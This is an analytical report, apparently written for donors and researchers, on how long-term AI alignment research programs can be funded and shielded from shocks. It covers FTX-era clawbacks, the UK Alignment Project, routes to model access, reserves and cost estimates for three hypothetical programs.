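Groups that had already received their money could also have to return it. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate try to recover certain payments from the 90 days before the filing, and some from the two years before it. The two-year claims are harder to prove, but they could reach all of the Future Fund's grants because the fund was less than nine months old. According to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, FTX's lawyers listed over 1,200 charitable donations by the company and pursued the largest first. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarizing a Reuters report, describes some grantees waiting for promised money while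 others tried to give theirs back.

The Alignment Research Center announced that it would return $1.25 million it had received from the FTX Foundation because it had decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, according to a statement preserved by Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy gave the center $1.25 million for two years of general support in the same month that FTX collapsed, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center*. The matching amounts suggest that this grant replaced the FTX money, though Open Philanthropy did not describe it that way.

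Effective Ventures, which housed several charitable projects, paid the FTX estate $26.8 million. This equaled everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. The settlement let its projects raise money again without donors worrying that their gifts would go to FTX's creditors.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the AI Alignment Forum, had a harder time. By its own account it had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it before the collapse. It offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and was in debt until about the third quarter.

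Many individual researchers had no organization to support them when they lost funding. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited people in this position to apply for help. Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, which helped people find other work but did not necessarily allow them to continue their research.

Open Philanthropy could rescue some grantees because it was large and did not depend on FTX. Nobody could easily do the same if Coefficient failed now. The other donors in the bulletin together expect to give about $780 million in 2026, and their own grantees are counting on much of it.

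A financially healthy donor can also withdraw, and a small change to its budget can eliminate all of a grantee's funding. In 2024 Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, stopped funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise".

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund outside researchers. It started with £15 million and now has £27 million from a coalition of governments, companies and foundations. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's research agency ARIA. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's money paid for more projects without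 influencing how the institute chose them.

More than 800 teams applied for alignment research grants from the UK AI Security Institute, which invited 101 to submit full proposals and chose 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. One project, by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

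The grants are short. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) recommends 4 to 6 months for grants the institute funds itself and 6 to 24 months for Alignment Project grants in general, so the length depends partly on which member of the coalition pays. Although the coalition has many funders, each research project may still have only one. For example, a Canadian research program funds the work of the Amii (2026) researchers in Alberta.

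Other grant terms make long-term research difficult. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. In exceptional cases, it makes one payment in advance. An average grant spread over 18 months comes to £25,000 a month. A university can cover that while it waits, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. The grants can't fund a whole PhD, and the agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

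*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists cloud computing, credits for commercial AI models and help from experts among the support grantees can get. The institute's alignment team was to provide much of the expert help, but some of its researchers have since left for Resolution, so grantees should check who will advise them.

Further funding after a grant ends isn't guaranteed. In February 2026 the UK government expected a second round of Alignment Project grants that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). The project's website now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the UK AI Security Institute expects to offer other academic grants (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). A team that started a six-month project in February, planning to reapply in the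 summer, would have finished in August with no second round to apply to. The Alignment Project is a good way to bring economists and mathematicians into the field, but it can't keep them there for five years.

### What money can't buy

Some alignment researchers need access to the internals of private models or need to train large models themselves. OpenAI concedes in its grant announcement that such work is often difficult for independent researchers. Companies can reasonably refuse access, since a stolen copy of a model could be dangerous.

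A company can also withdraw access it has already given. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that many academic papers relied on. After researchers complained, it kept the model available to them through a special program. Without such an exception, a study that runs for several years could lose the model it depends on before it is finished.

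Independent groups have four main ways to get models and compute.

| Route | What researchers can do | Usual limit | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Examine, alter and retrain a model | Little information about how the developer trained it | Nobody, once they have a copy |
| Company access programs | Send prompts, and sometimes test models before release | Rarely includes internal activity | The company |
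| Public computing centers | Run and train models of their choice | Limited chips and time, and no private models | The center |
| Contracts with developers | Whatever the contract allows | Few groups can get one | Either party, as the contract allows |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the safest basis for a long program. Cammarata's study of neurons used one, Qwen3-32B. A small grant can fund a lot of this work. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how $25,000 paid for six months of work by Joseph Bloom, who released a widely used software library for interpretability research and worked with Google DeepMind on tools for its open-weight Gemma models. But the best open-weight models are usually less capable than the best private ones, and developers rarely release their training data or intermediate versions. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both for its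 OLMo models, which makes them more useful for studying how training shapes behavior, though they are less capable.

Company access programs are better suited to testing current models than to long-horizon research. OpenAI's program for researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits, which is enough for a small set of experiments on a model's answers. Some groups get much more access. Apollo Research has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and Eleos AI ran welfare evaluations of Claude Opus 4. These arrangements suit groups whose results the company wants before a launch, while groups studying questions that take longer to answer have less to offer in return.

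Public computing centers can help with training experiments, but only at a modest scale. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Many research groups share those chips, which provide about 0.3% of the computing capacity Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had that year.

Contracts can give outsiders the deepest access. METR has worked with Anthropic's internal data, and the UK AI Security Institute tests some models before release. But both got their access as evaluators. The US order to cut off non-US users also showed that a developer may be unable to keep a promise of access. No leading developer seems to have publicly guaranteed an independent alignment group several years of access to its models' internals.

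A guarantee of model access should name the model versions, let researchers record the models' internal activity, and require the company to keep those versions available until the program ends. It should also settle in advance what the group may publish. If the company withdraws early, it could pay for the time the group needs to move its work to an open-weight model. For a team costing $4 million a year, six months of repeated work would cost $2 million. A small nonprofit has little power to insist on these terms, but a donor like Coefficient could negotiate one agreement for all its grantees.

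### Research that needs no special access

Theoretical work needs far less from developers. Bergemann and Morris can study incentives without access to the internals of a private model. Coefficient also gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Donors who want to fund research that no company can interrupt should start with projects like these.

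Resolution is a large test of this approach. Its researchers want reasons to trust an AI system before anyone trains it, and argue in their launch announcement that a proof is worth a thousand experiments. They plan small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs. They rely on commercial AI models to speed up the mathematics, but unlike a team studying the internals of one private model, they can switch suppliers if a company cuts them off.

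A proof depends on assumptions that real models may not satisfy, so someone with access to those models eventually has to check the assumptions. A theory group can put that off for years, though, and by then a developer may want the result enough to provide access.

### Terms a donor should offer

A promise of notice does not protect a team if the donor goes bankrupt, as the Future Fund's grantees found. Donors should therefore pay part of a long-term grant in advance. For example, a donor that promises a team $4 million a year for five years could pay $8 million at the start and $4 million at the beginning of each of the next three years. The team would then have at least a year's money in the bank until the fifth year began. If the donor had to decide on renewal before then, the team would get a year's notice of a refusal.

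That last $4 million could fund the team for 12 months at full strength or for the 18-month taper described earlier. Finding another sponsor takes roughly 18 months, and the team would need a further $2 million in reserve to stay at full strength for that long.

A group's reserve should come from someone other than its main donor. If the main donor turns out to be a fraud, as Bankman-Fried did, the bankruptcy estate may demand back money the group has already received, and a large advance payment makes that demand larger. Before accepting several years' money at once, a group should find out where it comes from and get legal advice on what would happen if the donor failed.

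Adding a second funder for running costs makes a group less likely to lose all its funding, but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. A group with one donor has a 41% chance of losing all its funding within five years. With two donors who each pay half and decide independently, the chance that both leave falls to 17%, but the chance that at least one leaves rises to 65%. However, two donors who both depend on AI companies' shares might leave together.

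Small donors can also find groups that large ones have missed. Manifund, which lets selected individuals give away other people's money, provided $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund values its stake at 53 times the original amount, based on Resolution's grant. This valuation shows that Manifund found a group Coefficient would later want to fund, but it doesn't yet show that the research works.

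### What a long commitment costs the donor

Donors object that long grants stop them from moving money to better work. The objection is serious in a field that changes quickly, and Coefficient expects to turn down even good proposals to fund its most important ones. But the terms above leave donors a lot of freedom. If the donor in the example finds something better at the end of year two, it can keep the last $8 million of its $20 million, and the team keeps $4 million for its final year. If the new project would produce 50% more value per dollar, leaving that $4 million with the old team costs the donor the equivalent of $2 million in research. With a one-in-five chance of such an exit, the expected cost is $400,000, or 2% of the grant.

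The cost could be higher, because people may leave during the final year and those who stay may get less done. A long grant also saves the donor's staff time. Coefficient reports that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Over six years, two-year grants require three full investigations of the same group, while a six-year grant requires one full investigation and a lighter review.

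A donor can also guarantee only part of a grant, as Coefficient did with Resolution. About a third of that grant depends on hiring and compute needs, not on early research results. The donor can hold back money until the group can use it, without pushing researchers toward low-risk questions.

Smaller donors have to be more careful. Five-year grants of $4 million a year to two groups would take up more than a quarter of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's expected giving in 2026. A donor of that size could instead fund the $2 million reserve for each of several groups and leave the running costs to a larger donor.

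## Choosing an arrangement for three example programs

The three research programs below and their costs are invented. The first is a group of ten theorists who need little compute and cost $5 million a year. The second has forty interpretability researchers who study the internals of current models, and it costs $60 million a year. The third is a team of twenty inside a large AI company. They train models in different ways to learn how training shapes behavior, and they need 1% of the company's research and development compute, plus $20 million a year for pay.

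Each program has to get through five possible shocks. The sponsor's revenue may fall by 30%, a new research chief may merge teams, the donor's main stock may lose 80% of its value, the government may change, or a developer may withdraw access to its models.

### What each shock takes away

The table shows what a program could lose under each arrangement. "Access" covers compute and models. The sponsor is the funding agency for a government center and the donor for an endowed institute or a grantee. The new research chief takes over the organization that employs the team.

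| Shock | Company revenue | Ring-fenced budget | Endowment | Government center | Multi-year grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's revenue falls 30% | Money, people | None if the terms hold | None | Money, people | Unpaid money, people |
| New chief merges teams | Mandate, people | People; mandate if the terms are vague | Mandate, people | Mandate, people | People; mandate if the terms are vague |
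| Donor's main stock falls 80% | Money, people if it is the company's stock | People if it is the company's stock | Money, people if the institute kept the stock | None | Unpaid money, people |
| Government changes | None | None | Mandate if trustees give in to pressure | Money, people, mandate | None if the donor is private |
| Developer withdraws models | Access if managers shut out their own team | None if the terms cover models | Access, mandate | Access, mandate | Access, mandate |

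An endowment protects funding best, but a developer's own staff have the most secure access to its models. A program that needs both stable funding and model access has to combine arrangements. A new leader can merge teams under any of the five arrangements, so every program also needs a written charter that names its research question.

A large company could lose 30% of its revenue without having to cut a program this small. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. At that rate, losing 30% of its revenue for a year would cost about $20 billion. If Anthropic were paying for the forty interpretability researchers, cutting them would recover 0.3% of the loss. But research would be an early target, because the company also has $265.6 billion in fixed computing payments to make (Linford, 2026,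 *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote*).

A change of government does the most damage to a government center. *Reviewing FFRDC’s* explains that the head of an FFRDC's sponsoring agency makes the final decision on whether to renew it. A new president usually appoints a new agency head. Governments can also cut off models that private groups depend on. The US Commerce Department did this with its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

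### Ten theorists

The theorists are easy to protect because they need little besides salaries. I would give them a seven-year spend-down fund. At a 4% real return, paying $5 million a year for seven years takes about $30 million up front. Another $5 million would cover the 18-month taper, for a total of $35 million. A permanent endowment would take $125 million and might outlast the research question it was meant to fund.

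An independent nonprofit should hold the fund and employ the theorists, even if they work in rented rooms at a university. The donor should sell stock and give the cash, so that a later crash can't reduce the gift, and the nonprofit should spread the money across many investments. A fall in the donor's revenue would then not affect the program's funding for seven years.

The nonprofit's founding document should name the research question and require the trustees' consent to change it, so that a new director could not merge the group into something else. A new government would have no grant to cancel, though it could still pressure the trustees. If a developer stopped giving the group access to its model, the theorists could buy access to another company's model to help with their mathematics.

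The donor gives up the right to take the money back. To limit waste if the question stops mattering, the donor could name another alignment program in advance to receive whatever is left. After three years that would be about $18 million, in addition to the money for the taper. The nonprofit should also hold the 30-month reviews described earlier so the group doesn't drift.

### Forty interpretability researchers

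The interpretability researchers have a harder choice. A developer could give them access to its newest models, but both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved their interpretability teams away from full reverse-engineering. The forty researchers could keep pursuing that goal at an independent nonprofit, but they would have to negotiate for access to models.

I would choose the nonprofit, with five-year contracts for access to two developers' models. A government center might also get access, as Britain's has, but it would add the risk of a change of government. A permanent endowment would require $1.5 billion and would not include the right to examine any developer's models.

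Two donors whose wealth comes from different industries could each pay $30 million a year. The group should also hold a $90 million reserve. This would keep it running at full strength for 18 months if both donors left, or three years if only one did, while it looked for another sponsor.

The reserve belongs in cash or short-term government bonds. If the group kept it in AI shares and the shares fell 80%, $18 million would be left, less than four months' spending. But if the safe investments only keep pace with inflation while the donors' other investments earn 4% more, holding the reserve costs $3.6 million a year, or 6% of the group's budget.

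Ideally the reserve would come from neither of the main donors, but few others could provide it. Only four of the donors in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s figures expected to give at least $90 million in total in 2026. Several donors may have to build up the reserve over two or three years, and until they have, the group should grow more slowly than its income allows.

The developers will also have security costs. Researchers who can see a model's internal activity can more easily reverse-engineer it, and might recover its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests reducing that risk by keeping the model on the developer's servers or having outsiders work on site. Suppose a secure workspace and a few support engineers cost $3 million a year at each developer, and the group pays.

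| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Forty researchers, including their compute | $300 million |
| 18-month reserve | $90 million |
| Secure access at two developers | $30 million |
| Total | $420 million |

The donors would get the $90 million back, or could use it for a renewal, if nothing went wrong.

These figures assume that the group's compute costs stay level. If half of the $60 million pays for compute and that half doubles every two years, running the group for five years costs about $490 million. After two years the reserve would cover only about 12 months of spending, and after four years only about seven. The donors should therefore define it as 18 months of current spending and top it up every year.

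### What the $90 million can't buy

The reserve can pay salaries and rent chips, but it can't make a developer give researchers access to its models. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports a December 2026 dispute over a four-month pilot at OpenAI. Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that Apollo might now be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users, a problem more money would not have solved.

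Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). "Employee level" is too vague for a contract, since permissions vary widely among employees.

Anthropic has been more generous. It gave METR employee-level access to internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But Anthropic expects these evaluators to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as compute use, none of which requires it to let forty people spend five years on a question of their own.

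If one developer withdraws, the group can shift work to the other. But both might have to obey the same government order, so the group should also keep part of its work running on open-weight models. Moving everything to those models could mean repeating six months of work, at a cost of $30 million. If both donors left at once, the remaining $60 million would last a year. The early-withdrawal payment suggested earlier would help, but a developer obeying a government order would probably refuse to make it.

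Even after a successful move, the group would have to postpone any question about failures that appear only in the newest models.

Money in the bank also can't stop developers from hiring the group's researchers, although it removes one reason to leave. It doesn't protect the group's mandate either, because a donor who wants quick results can insist on them when the grant comes up for renewal. The grant agreement should therefore name the research question and leave the review to an independent panel.

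### A team that needs a share of a company's compute

The training team would almost have to work inside a large developer. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research and development, as it did in 2025, 1% of the research and development compute costs about $250 million. If the company's spending doubled every year, the same share would cost $4 billion in year five, about four times what Coefficient Giving was on track to give away in 2026.

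No donor could promise that, but for the company it would still be 1% of research compute. Anthropic estimated that all its safety work used six times that share in one week of July 2026. The company should reserve the compute on the terms proposed earlier and pay the salaries from a central charge on revenue.

A fall in revenue might threaten the team's salaries more than its compute. A company with long contracts for chips has to pay for them even when customer demand falls, so lending some to researchers costs it little. But managers might prefer to train the next model faster or rent the chips out, so the reservation needs a rule for years when revenue falls as well as for chip shortages.

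A new research chief is the greater danger. The company could require the board's consent before anyone closes the program, moves its staff or changes its question. Taking the team's compute from the share that serves customers would also help, because the new chief would then have less to gain by taking it back. In the main example in Gan's model, shifting compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, cut the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That was within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capability research. The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and apply to safety research as a whole, but they suggest that a company could give safety research more compute without slowing its next model and lose little of the benefit.

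A crash in a donor's stock would matter only if it was stock in the company itself. Deferred cash would give researchers some reason to stay when their shares had lost most of their value. A change of government would do little direct damage, although new export rules could restrict which employees may use a model. The chip reservation should also cover model access, so that managers can't supply the chips but withhold the models.

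Finally, an outside nonprofit could hold $30 million, enough to pay the twenty researchers for 18 months if the company broke its promise. The nonprofit could employ them while they looked for another developer or did smaller experiments on open-weight models. The company should pay this money upfront, since it might refuse after a dispute.

| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Researchers' pay | $100 million |
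| Deferred cash, at $150,000 a year each | $15 million |
| Outside audit, at an assumed $1 million a year | $5 million |
| Outside reserve | $30 million |
| Compute, if spending doubles every year | $7.75 billion |

The last three protections cost $50 million, less than 1% of the compute bill, so expense is a poor reason for a company to refuse them. Even with all of them, this is the least secure of the three programs because its experiments depend on one company. The outside reserve would save the researchers' jobs for a while, but not most of their work.

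### What an outsider should ask to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification that draws on secure access to non-public information. Few journalists, donors or job applicants can get such access, but they can ask for documents and a few figures. Compute is a good place to start, because Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

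Where a company publishes its answer also matters. Dean and Larsen recommend including compute reports in the safety framework that California requires, and later in financial disclosures, because a company can face penalties for false statements there. Anthropic's yearly Public Benefit Report would be another natural place for figures on individual programs. The 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) ends with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members could say whether the company had kept its promises.

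If a sponsor claims to have protected a program, an outsider should ask for:

- The signed agreement, including its end date, the permitted reasons for stopping and the names of those who can change it.
- The amount of money the sponsor could not withdraw tomorrow, expressed in months of the program's current spending.
- Each funder's share of the budget and the main source of that funder's wealth.
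- The size of the reserve, what it is invested in and who can spend it.
- The compute promised, requested, refused and delivered in each of the last four quarters, with the total from which the company calculates any percentage.
- The model access contract, including the versions covered, whether researchers can examine internals, and what the developer owes if it withdraws early.
- The team's charter and every earlier version, along with its head count and leader on the same date in each of the last three years.
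- For a company, the clause in its certificate or trust agreement that applies to this program, if there is one.
- For an FFRDC, the sponsoring agreement, which must cover termination, according to SamSearch, and the latest budget that the legislature has approved.
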